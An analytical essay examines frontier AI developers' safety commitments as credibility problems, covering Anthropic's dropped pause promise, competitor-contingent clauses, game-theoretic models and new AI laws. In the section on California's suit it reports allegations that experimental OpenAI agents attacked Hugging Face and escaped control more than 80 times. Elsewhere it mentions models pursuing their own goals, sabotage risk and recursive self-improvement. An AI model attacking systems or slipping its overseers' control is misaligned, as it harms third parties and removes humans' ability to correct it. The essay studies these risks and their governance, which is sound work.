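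Under version 3.4, if AI tools doubled the speed of research while a chip shortage halved it, progress would continue at its old pace and Anthropic would not count the threshold as crossed. The company says it wants the threshold to capture the start of dramatic self-improvement, in which each gain speeds up the next, and that this has been hard to define.

The timing of version 3.0 is the sceptics' best evidence. On 10 February 2026 Anthropic announced that its model Claude Opus 4.6 had not crossed AI R&D-4, the point at which a model could fully do the job of an entry-level researcher at the company. But it added that confidently ruling this out was becoming difficult and required more subjective judgment than it liked. Crossing the threshold would have obliged Anthropic to explain publicly how it had dealt with the danger of models pursuing their own goals. Two weeks later, version 3.0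 removed both the threshold and the obligation. This timing fits time inconsistency but doesn't prove it. Anthropic still published a report on the risk of sabotage by Opus 4.6, and companies often learn what a safeguard involves only when they have to build it, so changes just before a threshold would be common even among honest developers.

Version 3.4 was still the latest in mid-November 2026, when Zinner linked to it in *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (2026). Further changes may come in a separate framework on the pace of AI development, which Anthropic plans by 15 January 2027 under its 19 October roadmap, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Plans AI Development Pace Framework by Jan. 15, 2027* (2026).

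### Anthropic's argument for giving up the pause

Anthropic justified version 3.0 as a response to a collective action problem, in which no party can achieve alone what all of them need. If one developer paused while others went ahead without strong safeguards, Anthropic argued, "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace", and the careful ones would lose their ability to do safety research. The policy therefore separates what the company will do whatever happens from what it thinks the whole industry should do. For example, it recommends that the industry adopt security strong enough to stop states from stealing a model's weights.

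In the announcement that came with the new version, Anthropic (2026) gave three further reasons:

- Its models had come close to some thresholds without clearly passing them. They did well on most quick biology tests, so the company could no longer argue convincingly that the risk was low, but it could not show that the risk was high either. Longer laboratory studies took so much time that stronger models were out before the results were in.
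- The American government had turned towards competitiveness and growth.
- The safeguards for later levels might be impossible for a single company. The strictest security level defined by RAND is "currently not possible" according to RAND itself.

Anthropic could have defined those later safeguards loosely enough to meet them easily, but it rejected this as contrary to the spirit of the policy.

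The collective-action argument rests on a forecast. Anthropic wrote that the situation in which a careful developer pauses and reckless ones overtake it "has not yet arisen" but looked likely enough to prepare for, and the July version kept that sentence. In the assurance game of the previous section, this is a developer that puts the chance of its rivals holding back below two thirds and so decides to race before any of them has done anything at a threshold. That can be rational. But if a developer withdraws its promise because of a forecast, its rivals can't win the promise back by behaving better, as they could if it had responded to what they actually did. The withdrawal also gives each rival a reason to lower its own estimate of the chance that everyone else will hold back.

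### Karnofsky's defence

Holden Karnofsky, who had helped invent if-then commitments, joined Anthropic in January 2025 and led the rewrite. In *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, Karnofsky (2026) defended the rewrite in his own name and went further than the company. He does not regard the race to powerful AI as a coordination problem, and he thinks some companies close behind the leaders would see a rival's pause "as an opportunity rather than a warning". If he is right, no shared threshold can restrain those companies. He named none of them, so outsiders can't check the claim.

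Karnofsky says the old policy also gave Anthropic an incentive to reach the wrong conclusions. The company's leaders saw a reasonable chance of crossing the next biological-weapons or AI-research thresholds within two years. Everyone knew that declaring a crossing could badly damage the company, because the policy would then require a pause or a slowdown. Karnofsky felt "an enormous amount of pressure" to find that the models lacked the relevant abilities or that the safeguards were on track. He doesn't think Anthropic made unreasonable calls. But rivals see only whether a company says it has crossed a threshold, and a promise to stop makes that statement less reliable.

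He also did not expect a pause to scare the world into action. He thought that if a company stopped alone when nobody could prove that the danger was high, it would seem to be raising a false alarm.

He was more positive about the policy's effect inside Anthropic. It got many busy departments to work together on filters against biological-weapons misuse, and he believes the filters would have been weaker without it. He thought this happened mainly because everyone knew that leadership had publicly declared the goal and that missing it would be embarrassing, and less because of the threat of a pause. The goal was hard but achievable, and he compared it to a five-kilometre run, where a runner goes faster chasing a personal record than a world record. Protecting model weights from the best-equipped states was not achievable without halting development, potentially for years.

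His account fits the reputation condition fairly well. Anthropic kept its promise on filters, whose burden it called reasonable, and dropped the promise that might have made it fall behind its competitors. The risk of embarrassment was enough to make it keep the filters. On this evidence, the sceptics' stronger claim, that voluntary thresholds change nothing, is wrong, but their claim about promises to stop holds up.

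Karnofsky largely agrees with them on this point. He does not believe any leading company would pause or slow down significantly on its own because of such a policy. If a company had made the promise just to look good, he expected it to drop the promise as soon as keeping it became a burden. Asked whether regulators would now dismiss companies' safety standards as "cheap talk", he answered that companies were not planning to meet those standards alone, and that regulators might as well know it. He preferred to make the change early and on principle, because abandoning the promise at the last moment would teach other developers that they could scrap such commitments when inconvenient.

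### GovAI's assessment

Williams and Freund, writing for GovAI, disliked version 3.0 at first but came to view it more favourably. They saw three options for Anthropic. It could keep the promise and pause, which would mean falling behind. It could keep the promise and use its exception, by then much wider than in 2023, but this would tempt it to understate how much risk its own models added. Or it could drop the promise openly, which they preferred. They also noted that Anthropic had not lowered any safeguard already in place.

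Williams and Freund still saw a loss in dropping the old promise. It had made releasing a model without adequate safeguards more damaging to the company's reputation, so in Barro and Gordon's terms it increased V. An actual pause would also have been a credible signal that the company took the danger seriously. They did not expect the same effect from a report in which the company calls the risk unacceptable but justifies the release anyway. They worried that companies which had modelled their frameworks on Anthropic's would now weaken them without adding any transparency. They also thought Anthropic could have made more promises that did not depend on rivals, such as a minimum level of staff or investment for its safety goals.

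These specialists were less alarmed than others, partly because they had never thought a pause likely. The promise had little credibility with such specialists to begin with, but others had believed it.

### Did Anthropic break a promise?

Oliver Habryka, who runs the online forum LessWrong, gives the most detailed account for the case against. In comments that Mowshowitz collected, he says Anthropic employees told him more than a dozen times that the RSP "binds them to a mast". Some said they were ready to pause if they could not protect their models from state-backed hackers. Habryka had raised the matter because he thought the company had already broken an understanding that it would not push the frontier of AI capabilities. Ruben Bloom reports the same sequence. He says people told him in 2022 that Anthropic would not push the frontier and later pointed him to the RSP, which then did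 not hold either.

In defence, Karnofsky stresses that the text always allowed revision, though he concedes that people could easily get the impression of a binding promise and that Anthropic was responsible for that impression. Habryka himself says that Karnofsky described the policy to him in weaker terms than other employees did. Hubinger maintains that he said only that the policy stated clear lines, never that the lines would not move. He now thinks people should put less faith in the theory behind such policies. Robert Long, another participant, thought the dispute was largely about the word "commitment".

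Both sides agree on more than their tone suggests. Habryka called the old policy "obviously unworkable" and thought Anthropic was right to abandon it, but he wanted the company to answer for having made the promise. Mowshowitz thanked Anthropic for announcing the change before it had to act on it, which he thought was better than quietly breaking the policy later. But he also said that people had relied on the promises, and that breaking them makes future trust harder, both between companies and between companies and governments. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a long-standing critic of AI companies, wrote that he did not feel betrayed because he had never given the policy any credence.

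Anthropic did not violate the text of its policy when it adopted version 3.0, because the policy allowed amendments and the company had not declared any model to be past a threshold whose safeguards it lacked. But it did break a promise by the standard of what its employees had led people to expect, and Karnofsky's concession makes that hard to deny. Competitors have little reason to care about the difference. They need to know whether the promise will still be in force when a model reaches the threshold, and amending it away beforehand removes it just as surely as a breach.

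Hubinger had once thought there was a substantial chance that the policy would force Anthropic to pause, and Habryka set up a prediction market on the question. The market comes close to measuring how far people believed in the pause, and by April 2026 it stood at about 0 percent. But Anthropic had dropped the promise by then, so the figure is little evidence of what people believed in 2023 or 2024. The people cited here are commentators, forum users and Anthropic's own staff. None of them speaks for a rival developer, and how far OpenAI or Google DeepMind ever counted on Anthropic to stop remains unknown.

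### A threshold arrives after the promise has gone

On 10 November 2026, in a filing for its planned share sale, Anthropic announced that it had met its threshold for automated AI research. Zinner reports that the company based this conclusion on its overall rate of progress and what it expected from future models, not on observations of current ones. A week earlier, it had told investors that it might meet the threshold imminently and might rewrite the policy, according to Ghosts in the Machine's *Anthropic* (2026). METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) found it plausible that the company had already met the threshold by mid-July.

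This threshold is the successor to AI R&D-5, one of the two thresholds that Karnofsky said would have required a pause or slowdown under the old policy. Under version 3.4, it calls for ambitious security research, comprehensive records of the company's own AI development, systematic tests of its models' behaviour and published reports. The company had therefore dropped its promise to pause less than nine months before the event it was meant for, much as the theory of time inconsistency would predict.

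However, the announcement also supports Karnofsky's view. Anthropic declared the crossing early, based on a forecast, which would have been much harder if the declaration had obliged it to stop. Its duty to warn investors about risks may partly explain this candour.

Then, on 30 November, Anthropic paused the general release of new advanced models so that safety and security measures could keep up, as Eadicicco (2026) reports in *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*. So a company may hold back even after withdrawing its general promise to do so. Mowshowitz had written in April that he would publicly admit he had been wrong about Anthropic if it ever paused for an extended period in a way that really hurt its own interests.

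## The middle case: promises that depend on what rivals do

A developer that will not promise to stop alone can still promise to stop if its rivals do. A promise that depends on what rivals do is a competitor-contingent commitment. Its supporters say little is lost by adding the condition, because an unconditional promise that nobody expects a company to keep would not anchor expectations anyway. Williams and Freund preferred honesty about a company's constraints to commitments it would not follow in practice for roughly this reason. By December 2026 OpenAI was also arguing that a developer that holds back alone can fall behind, according to *OpenAI proposes shared safety checks before labs build more capable AI* (2026).

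The earlier assurance game shows why a conditional promise is easier to believe than an unconditional one. A developer gets 4 if both hold back, 3 if it races alone, 2 if both race and 0 if it holds back alone. If it has promised to hold back whatever happens and its rival races, it can raise its payoff from 0 to 2 by breaking its word. Time inconsistency does not arise if it has promised to hold back only when its rival does, because in that case it gets 4 by keeping the promise and 3 by breaking it. If racing alone is worth 5, however, the developer would gain by breaking even the conditional promise.

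The conditional promise is believable because the developer is promising only what it would want to do anyway. The promise can reassure a rival that doubts whether the developer prefers joint restraint, but the rival still can't tell from it whether to expect restraint or a race.

### Anthropic's three scenarios

Appendix A of Anthropic's policy, in the version in force since 8 July 2026, lists the company's commitments that depend on what competitors do. Two of them concern "highly capable" models, meaning those that Anthropic concludes have crossed its threshold for automated AI research. A model crosses this threshold if it could replace all of Anthropic's research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost, or if it contributes to a doubling of the pace of AI progress.

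| Scenario | Trigger | Evidence required | Promise | Delay promised? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic in the lead | Anthropic has, or is about to have, a highly capable model, and no competitor soon will | "Clear evidence" about competitors | Require a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained | Yes, until Anthropic no longer believes it has a significant lead |
| Competitors have strong safety measures | All competitors that have such a model, or soon will, can argue strongly that they have contained the risk | "Strong evidence" about all of them | Match or exceed their overall reduction of risk | Yes, until Anthropic can do so |
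| General upleveling | One competitor has a significantly better safeguard, which Anthropic could adopt at similar or lower cost | "Strong evidence" about that safeguard | Make a significant effort to match or exceed it | Not necessarily |

The lead scenario preserves part of the pause that Anthropic withdrew in February 2026. The "strong argument" it requires is demanding. At the research threshold, Anthropic recommends that developers show that even users backed by leading states could not do much more harm with the model or its stolen weights, that insiders could not misuse the model, and that it is unlikely to cause a catastrophe on its own. But Anthropic promises to wait for such an argument only while it is safely ahead, when a delay would hurt its competitive position least.

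Anthropic doesn't promise to delay if a close competitor has weak safeguards, which is the situation it gave as its reason for rewriting the policy. It also makes no such promise if it can't tell how good the competitor's safeguards are. It concedes that it will often lack the information to determine whether a scenario applies and will have to use its judgment.

The strong-safety scenario is also hard to establish because it must hold for all competitors. Suppose Anthropic has four close competitors and treats 90 percent confidence as strong evidence. If it judges each company independently, it must be about 97 percent sure of each one, since 0.974⁴ is roughly 0.9. Good documentation from two or three competitors is not enough if the fourth publishes little.

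Anthropic's announcement in November 2026 that it had met the research threshold brought the two delay commitments closer to use, but it is not clear that they apply. Anthropic defines "highly capable" as a property of a particular model, but it did not base the announcement on observations of its current models. The policy also lets Anthropic pause outside the three scenarios, so a pause does not show that one of them has occurred.

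### OpenAI's clause and its relatives

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025), dated 15 April of that year, starts from the other end. OpenAI sets its own safeguards for two levels of ability, High and Critical, and may then relax them if another developer produces a system at either level without comparable safeguards. It must meet these conditions:

- It has rigorously confirmed that the other developer has done this.
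- It judges that the change would not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm, which it defines as thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage.
- It publicly acknowledges the change.
- It keeps its safeguards more protective than the other developer's, and shares information to back up that claim.

The change can apply only to the capability area concerned, so a rival's careless release of a hacking model would not justify weaker protection against biological weapons.

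Fortune (2025) reported immediate criticism of the clause. In its own summary, OpenAI wrote only that it "may adjust our requirements", and listed the same conditions. The April 2025 version still appears to be in force. In May 2026, when OpenAI published a separate document on legal compliance, it called that version the foundation of its approach (OpenAI, 2026). OpenAI was rewriting the framework by August, according to *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (Constantin, 2026), but searches found no published replacement.

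OpenAI may loosen its safeguards only if it has proof that a rival is careless, while Anthropic must delay only if it has proof that its rivals are careful. If neither company knows anything about its rivals, OpenAI's safeguards stay where they are and Anthropic has no duty to wait. Anthropic's policy used to work more like OpenAI's. Williams and Freund observe that the company started from a high level of protection and could lower it if competitors did not match it. It now starts from a lower level and raises it only if competitors do the same or if it has a clear lead.

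OpenAI's framework also lets rivals' conduct count in a less visible way. When its Safety Advisory Group, an internal committee, decides whether a model's safeguards are sufficient, it considers the "baseline risk" from other companies' models and the safeguards on them. None of the clause's conditions apply to this step, so the committee could accept somewhat weaker safeguards because a rival's model was already available, without OpenAI announcing an adjustment. OpenAI has not disclosed how much weight the committee gives to this baseline.

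Other companies have used looser wording. In February 2025 Google DeepMind wrote that its adoption of its own protocols might depend on whether other organisations adopted similar ones, but it set no conditions like OpenAI's. Meta's framework of the same month built the dependence into the threshold itself, which is based on whether a model would "uniquely" enable a catastrophe. A model that offers nothing beyond what a rival has already released would probably stay below such a threshold. Amazon's moving baseline for biological weapons has a similar effect. With thresholds like these, a rival's release can weaken a commitment without anyone invoking an exception.

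### Two developers who promise to match each other

Suppose developers A and B reach the same threshold, and each has promised to hold if the other holds and otherwise to race. Two sincere companies could still race each other, because both keep their promises whether they both hold or both race. The promises rule out only the outcome in which one holds while the other races.

The outcome then depends on what each developer does before it knows what the other is doing. One default is to hold until there is evidence that the rival is racing, which resembles OpenAI's clause. The opposite default is to race until there is evidence that the rival is holding, which resembles Anthropic's strong-safety scenario. The table uses the same payoffs as before and shows the result when neither developer has evidence about what the other is doing.

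| | B holds by default | B races by default |
|---|---|---|
| **A holds by default** | Both hold and get 4 | A gets 0, B gets 3 |
| **A races by default** | A gets 3, B gets 0 | Both race and get 2 |

When the defaults differ, the outcome depends on which developer first learns what the other is doing. Suppose A holds by default and B races by default. If B first learns that A is holding, B stops racing and both hold. If A first learns that B is racing, A starts racing too, and B never sees the restraint that would have persuaded it to stop. The second outcome seems more likely, because a new model is released publicly, while outsiders can see little evidence that a company has decided not to start a training run.

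Restraint by default can also collapse by mistake. Suppose that each month each developer has a 2 percent chance of wrongly concluding that the other is racing, and that one such mistake starts a race. The probability that restraint lasts a year is then 0.98²⁴, or about 62 percent. OpenAI's requirement of rigorous confirmation would make a developer less likely to act on a false alarm, but it would also slow the response when a rival really is racing.

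A developer that races by default could escape the deadlock by holding first for a limited time. Suppose the payoffs in the table are monthly, and A holds for two months while B continues to race. A gets 0 instead of 2 in each of those months, so it loses 4 in total. If B responds and both then hold for a year, A gains 2 a month, or 24 in all. The attempt is worthwhile if the chance that B responds is more than one in six. This assumes that A can resume the race where it left off, which is less plausible if a two-month lead helps B build its next model faster.

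#### A third developer without a promise

A third developer, C, that has promised nothing can release A and B from their promises. If A and B have promised to hold only when all close competitors hold, and C is visibly racing, either can race without breaking its word. They could still both choose to hold.

If the other developers don't know what C is doing, the outcome again depends on the default in their promises. If they promised to hold until someone is shown to be racing, C's silence doesn't release them. But if they promised to race until everyone is shown to be holding, C can prevent restraint just by publishing nothing, even if it would have been willing to stop.

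How long A and B delay also depends on how far behind C is. Anthropic counts only competitors that have a highly capable model or soon will, so a company far behind doesn't release Anthropic from its promise to delay. If C is six months behind A and B, they might delay for a few months before C counts as a competitor that will "soon" reach the threshold. That would give them some time for safety work, but to delay longer they would need C's agreement or a law that covers C.

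### When an exception protects a promise

Economists have studied a similar problem in central banking. *Optimal Commitment in Monetary Policy* (Lohmann, 1992) models a government that hands monetary policy to a central banker who dislikes inflation more than the government does. The government can still overrule the banker, but it suffers a loss if it does. In ordinary times that loss outweighs the gain from overruling, so the banker sets policy independently. After a very large shock to the economy, the banker gives way just enough to avoid being overruled.

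Lohmann found that the government should face some penalty for overruling the central banker, but not an unlimited one. With no penalty, the government would overrule the banker whenever it was tempted to create surprise inflation, so nobody would believe the banker's promise. But if the government could never overrule the banker, the banker could do serious harm by keeping inflation low during a crisis.

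The same reasoning applies to a developer's exception for reckless rivals. Suppose the developer gains 1 from lowering its safeguards in an ordinary year and 6 in a rare year when a reckless rival is about to overtake it. If it loses 0.5 by using the exception, it uses it every year and the promise is empty. If it loses 3, it uses the exception only in the rare year. If it loses 10, it never uses the exception, though it may be tempted to rewrite the whole framework instead. In a voluntary framework, the loss from a rewrite therefore limits how large the loss from using an exception can be.

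Another advantage of attaching the right penalty to an exception is that outsiders don't need to be able to verify the emergency. If they know the penalty is 3, they can infer from the exception's use that the developer had more than 3 to gain. But they can't tell whether that gain was good for society. In Lohmann's model, the government wants what is good for the economy but is tempted to pursue it by surprise, whereas a developer may value overtaking its rivals for reasons the public doesn't share.

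Anthropic's earlier exceptions show how a promise can lose this protection. The 2023 policy reserved its exception for an extreme emergency, but the second version, from October 2024, was much broader. Williams and Freund explain that it could apply whenever another developer had passed, or was about to pass, one of Anthropic's thresholds without equivalent safeguards. In a competitive industry, that could happen in an ordinary year. To use the exception, Anthropic would also have had to invest significantly in making the case for regulation to the American government, but lobbying is a small burden compared with a pause.

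OpenAI's clause also has a trigger that could easily occur, but using it requires more of the company. OpenAI must acknowledge publicly that it is using the clause, which invites criticism, and show that it remains safer than the rival it cites. The main weakness is that OpenAI decides for itself whether it has met these conditions, although its board can reverse its leaders' decision. The informal baseline assessment described above is less demanding, and if OpenAI can get the same result that way, it has little reason to use the clause.

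Anthropic's current policy sets conditions on arguing that its own models add little to the danger because rivals' models are already dangerous. When Anthropic relies partly on this argument and judges the industry's overall risk to be high, it must publish a report comparing its safeguards with its competitors'. It must also describe the benefits of continuing and what it has done to warn the public and encourage regulation. If the argument plays a major role, the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust must both approve. These steps make the decision more visible and harder to take casually, but unlike OpenAI's clause, they do not require Anthropic to stay safer than those rivals.

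Expectations can undermine an exception even when the penalty for using it is well chosen. Maurice Obstfeld's *Destabilizing Effects of Exchange-Rate Escape Clauses* (1997) examines governments that promise a fixed exchange rate but can abandon it if they accept a penalty. If people expect a devaluation, they demand higher wages and interest rates, which makes the fixed rate more painful to keep and can cause the devaluation they feared. Similarly, if developer A expects developer B to use its exception, A may speed up its own work as a precaution, which gives B the evidence it needs to use the exception.

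### Which rival sets the standard

Critics of competitor clauses fear that the least careful company will set the standard for everyone. OpenAI's requirement to stay more protective than the rival it cites limits this danger but does not remove it. Suppose A and B each block 95 percent of dangerous requests, and C offers an equally able model that blocks 40 percent. If A and B both have OpenAI's clause, each could drop to 41 percent, just above C. They could not then cite each other's cuts to go lower, because each must stay more protective than the rival it cites.

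Whether such a drop would meet OpenAI's condition on overall risk depends on how attackers behave. If they send 100 dangerous requests to each company, A and B each let 5 through before the change and C lets 60 through, for a total of 70. Afterwards, A and B each let 59 through, and the total rises to 178. But if attackers already send all 300 requests to C because its filters are weakest, 180 succeed both before and after. A company that wants to relax its safeguards has an interest in assuming the second case, so outsiders have good reason to check its calculation.

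Defenders of Anthropic's approach reply that conditional promises reward visible safety. Anthropic hopes these promises will help avoid an "inadvertent 'race to the bottom'" if other developers invest in demonstrating their safety clearly. Under the strong-safety scenario, if another company can show that it has contained the danger, Anthropic must reach the same standard before going further, so that company need not fear that Anthropic will overtake it by cutting corners.

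But a careful company receives this reward only if every other close competitor can show the same. If one of them can't or won't, Anthropic isn't obliged to delay for any of them. That weakens each company's incentive to make the demonstration, since a competitor it doesn't control can make the effort pointless. The problem is especially serious if, as Karnofsky suspects, some companies would treat a pause as an opportunity, because one such company near the frontier is enough to remove the reward for all the others.

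Upleveling is less fragile than the promise to delay. If even one competitor has a better safeguard that isn't too burdensome, Anthropic must try to match it, which is why Williams and Freund welcomed upleveling as support for a race to the top. The promise to delay, however, can be canceled by the least careful competitor near the frontier. The critics are therefore right about delay, though the defenders are right about safeguards that are easier to adopt. Anthropic has promised its protections against chemical and biological weapons unconditionally, so no competitor can release it from them.

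OpenAI has had at least one occasion when citing its rivals' conduct would have been a useful excuse. In August 2026 it could not rule out that Astra, its then-unreleased model, had reached its Critical threshold for cyberattacks. According to OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026), the company tightened security and paused internal work on Astra that did not meet the new controls. Constantin puts the computing overhead of the new monitoring at about 20 percent. OpenAI did not cite its rivals' conduct in that announcement, so the exception did not stop it from accepting a noticeable burden. This was a mild test, however, because OpenAI reported no rival with a comparable model and weaker safeguards.

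## The case for an outside authority, and the objections to it

A developer that makes a voluntary promise, conditional or not, judges for itself whether it has reached a threshold and whether its rivals' conduct excuses it from keeping the promise. Many people who want thresholds to restrain the whole industry therefore think someone else must enforce them. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, now agrees. He wrote in November 2026 that even if most leading companies behave safely, "all it takes is the defection of one company" to endanger the public, as Stanton (2026) reports in *Anthropic CEO names 5 principles for AI rules as Democrats eye oversight*.

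In the game from earlier sections, a developer whose rival holds gets 4 from holding and up to 5 from racing. If the rival races, the developer gets 0 from holding and 2 from racing. If enforcement adds an expected penalty of more than 2 for racing past the threshold, holding is better in both cases, so the developer no longer needs to trust its rival.

A developer still has to believe that the authority will impose the fine. The expected penalty is the fine multiplied by the chance of paying it, so if the authority punishes only one violation in four, the fine has to be above 8 to deter violations. A regulator that developers don't expect to enforce the rules has the same credibility problem as a developer that promises to pause.

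### Delegation to a stricter decision-maker

Central banking has a well-known answer to that problem. In *The Optimal Degree of Commitment to an Intermediate Monetary Target* (1985), Kenneth Rogoff proposed that a government hand monetary policy to an independent central banker who dislikes inflation more than society does. Lohmann's later work on exceptions built on this idea.

In the inflation example from the first section, a bank that shares society's preferences produces 4 percent inflation and a loss of 5 + 16/16 = 6. A banker who thinks inflation is twice as harmful as society does would choose 2 percent. People know this and expect 2 percent, so unemployment stays at 5 percent and society's loss falls to 5.25. With a banker who thinks inflation is four times as harmful, inflation is 1 percent and the loss is about 5.06. Society reduces its loss, measured by its own preferences, by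 giving the decision to someone who dislikes inflation more than it does.

Rogoff also included shocks to the economy, such as a jump in oil prices. A central banker who cared only about inflation would let unemployment rise too far after such a shock, so the best choice is someone who is stricter on inflation than society is but still cares about unemployment. By the same reasoning, the head of an AI regulator should fear a catastrophe more than the government does, but not so much that she blocks every useful model.

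Alberto Alesina and Lawrence Summers published the best-known evidence for independence in *Central Bank Independence and Macroeconomic Performance* (1993). They compared 16 rich countries from 1955 to 1988, using an index of how free each central bank was from its government. Inflation averaged about 3 percent in Germany and Switzerland, which had the most independent banks, and about 8 percent in New Zealand and Spain, which had the least independent. Independence had no clear relation to growth or unemployment, so keeping inflation low did not seem to have hurt either.

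This is weak evidence that independence causes low inflation. The sample is only sixteen countries, and countries that hate inflation may both create independent banks and elect governments that keep prices stable. Adam Posen made a similar argument in *Why Central Bank Independence Does Not Cause Low Inflation* (1993), tracing both independence and low inflation to the political strength of financial firms that oppose inflation. Cukierman, Webb and Neyapti, in *Measuring the Independence of Central Banks and Its Effect on Policy Outcomes* (1992), found that legal independence went with lower inflation in industrial countries but not in developing ones, where how often governments replaced the head of the bank predicted inflation better than legal independence did.

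An AI regulator could likewise look independent on paper and still give way when a government wants a model released. It would also start without the record of kept promises that the German central bank had by the 1980s.

### What the laws require

No country has given an AI regulator the independence of a central bank, but several governments have turned parts of the voluntary system into law.

The European Union's AI Act covers general-purpose models with "systemic risk", a group presumed to include any model whose training took more than 10²⁵ computing operations. A Code of Practice, published in July 2025, describes one way to comply. Developers that sign its safety chapter agree to define levels of risk, mostly in terms of what a model can do, and to proceed only if they judge the risks acceptable. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed the whole code, xAI signed only the safety chapter,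 and Meta refused to sign. The European Commission has been able to enforce the Act's rules for these models since August 2026.

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53) took effect in January 2026. Its main duties apply to developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue that have trained a model using more than 10²⁶ operations. These developers must publish a safety framework and follow it. New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act is similar and takes effect in January 2027.

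The US federal government chose a looser arrangement. An executive order of June 2026 called for a voluntary framework that would give the government early access to leading models.

| Regime | Main duties | Who sets the danger threshold | Maximum penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act and Code of Practice | Test models, reduce systemic risks, report serious incidents, secure the model | The developer, but the Commission can challenge its judgment | 3 percent of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher; the Commission can also restrict or withdraw a model |
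| California's SB 53 | Publish and follow a framework, report on each new model, report critical incidents within 15 days | The developer | $1 million per violation |
| New York's RAISE Act | Much the same, with 72 hours to report incidents | The developer | $1 million for a first violation, $3 million for later ones |
| US arrangement of June 2026 | Give the government access up to 30 days before release | The government, which has not published one | None in the order itself |

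One maximum fine under SB 53 is less than a day's revenue for even the smallest company that the main duties cover, since a company that earns $500 million a year takes in about $1.4 million a day. The European maximum is 3 percent of annual turnover, or about 11 days' worth for a company of any size, and an order to withdraw a model could hurt much more.

The computing limits in these laws determine only which developers the laws cover. A developer that learns to train more efficiently could build a dangerous model while staying under the limits. Each company still mostly defines for itself the point at which a model becomes dangerous, so the laws have not created the shared threshold that METR found missing from companies' policies.

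New York came close to a firmer rule, but lawmakers, like developers, can weaken a commitment before any model triggers it. The bill the legislature passed in June 2025 would have banned releasing any model that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm, with fines of up to $10 million, or $30 million for repeat violations. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it that December after legislators agreed to amendments that dropped the ban and cut the fines.

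The federal arrangement is formally voluntary but has had real force. Days after the order, the Commerce Department used export controls to make Anthropic withdraw its two most advanced models, and Anthropic could not restore them until 1 July. *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (Lawfare, 2026) reports one analysis that calls the result a licensing system in practice. In early November the administration was still refusing to release information on the framework, according to *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework* (The Information, 2026). Developers therefore know that the government can stop a model, but not which abilities would lead it to do so. This may make them cautious, but they have no announced threshold on which to base their expectations of one another.

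### How a company can escape by promising less

SB 53 makes a company follow its own framework, which gives outsiders something to enforce without requiring legislators to settle difficult technical questions. But the company also writes the framework, so it can reduce its risk of a violation by promising less.

Suppose a promise to pause earns a company goodwill worth 1, and the company sees a 30 percent chance that it will break the promise. If a breach would damage its reputation by 2, the expected loss is 0.6 and the promise is worth making. If the law adds a penalty of 3, the expected loss rises to 1.5 and the company is better off not promising. A company certain to keep its word would still make the promise. A legal penalty therefore makes the remaining promises more believable but reduces their number.

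Less than two months after SB 53 took effect, Anthropic dropped its general promise to pause. The law probably wasn't the main cause, since its fines are small and Anthropic gave other reasons. But SB 53 would not prevent a company from making such a change to the framework the law requires it to publish. The company would only have to publish the new version and its justification within 30 days.

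Companies can also keep their ambitious promises out of the legally enforceable document. Anthropic published a separate compliance framework for SB 53 in December 2025, and OpenAI published one in May 2026. Rivals who want to know what a developer must do, rather than what it hopes to do, have to read the compliance document.

A legal minimum standard would close much of this gap, because a company could not lower it by rewriting its own policy. The European code goes partway toward this, since a signatory must judge whether risks are acceptable before continuing, and the Commission can question that judgment. But the code sets no number or test result at which every developer must stop.

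### California's suit against OpenAI

A company's public statements can also bind it through older laws against deception. On 16 November 2026, California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI in a San Francisco court. In July, experimental OpenAI agents had attacked Hugging Face, a platform that hosts AI models. His *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* alleges that OpenAI misleadingly assured the public that it tested such experimental models under strict control and constant oversight. It also alleges that OpenAI broke its own internal policies and admitted losing control of its agents more than 80 times during testing.

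The title page of the complaint cites California's unfair competition and public nuisance laws but does not mention SB 53. Under the unfair competition law, the state can win by showing that a business practice was likely to deceive the public, without proving that any particular person relied on it. Each violation can bring a penalty of up to $2,500, and the state is also seeking court orders that would change OpenAI's conduct. These claims are still allegations, and no court had ruled on them when Bonta publicised the case in his newsletter on 22 November. The News International covered the newsletter in *California Attorney General gives details of lawsuit against OpenAI* (2026).

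The suit is a better test of claims about existing safeguards than of if-then commitments. "We monitor our agents constantly" is true or false when the company says it, whereas "we will pause if our model reaches this threshold" concerns the future. It would be much harder to prove deception by a company that sincerely meant such a commitment and later announced a change of plan. If California wins, rivals could put more trust in what a developer reports about its present safeguards, but they would learn little about whether it will stop at the next threshold. The developer's lawyers might also advise it to say less about both.

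### Amodei's five principles

On 30 November 2026 Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, proposed a law that would rely much less on companies' own promises. It has five principles:

1. **Risk assessment.** Companies assess the risk whenever they begin training a new frontier model or start using one internally. They also disclose serious incidents.
2. **Testing.** Government agencies, or organisations they license, must test models for dangers such as biological weapons, cyberattacks and loss of control. The government can block a release, and also training or internal use.
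3. **Embedded evaluators.** Outside assessors get roughly employee-like access to a company's safety practices.
4. **A speed limit.** The law prevents full recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems improve themselves without human involvement.
5. **Pacing.** The law moderates how fast AI capabilities advance across the industry.

The second principle would create the enforceable threshold that existing American laws lack, although Amodei's standard of "unacceptable risk" would leave an agency to set it. He wants a well-defined procedure to prevent arbitrary or secret decisions, and this would also help rivals predict what the agency will decide. Including internal use matters because a company could otherwise delay releasing a new model while already using it to speed up research.

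One version of the speed limit is a waiting period before a much more capable model may help build its successors. Suppose each model halves the time needed to build the next, starting from six months. The intervals are then 6 months, 3 months, 1.5 months and so on, which add up to less than 12 months however many models follow, so in principle progress would become explosive within a year. A wait of 14 days per model, which Stanton reports that Anthropic already applies to itself, would allow at most 26 steps a year, and a wait of three months would allow four.

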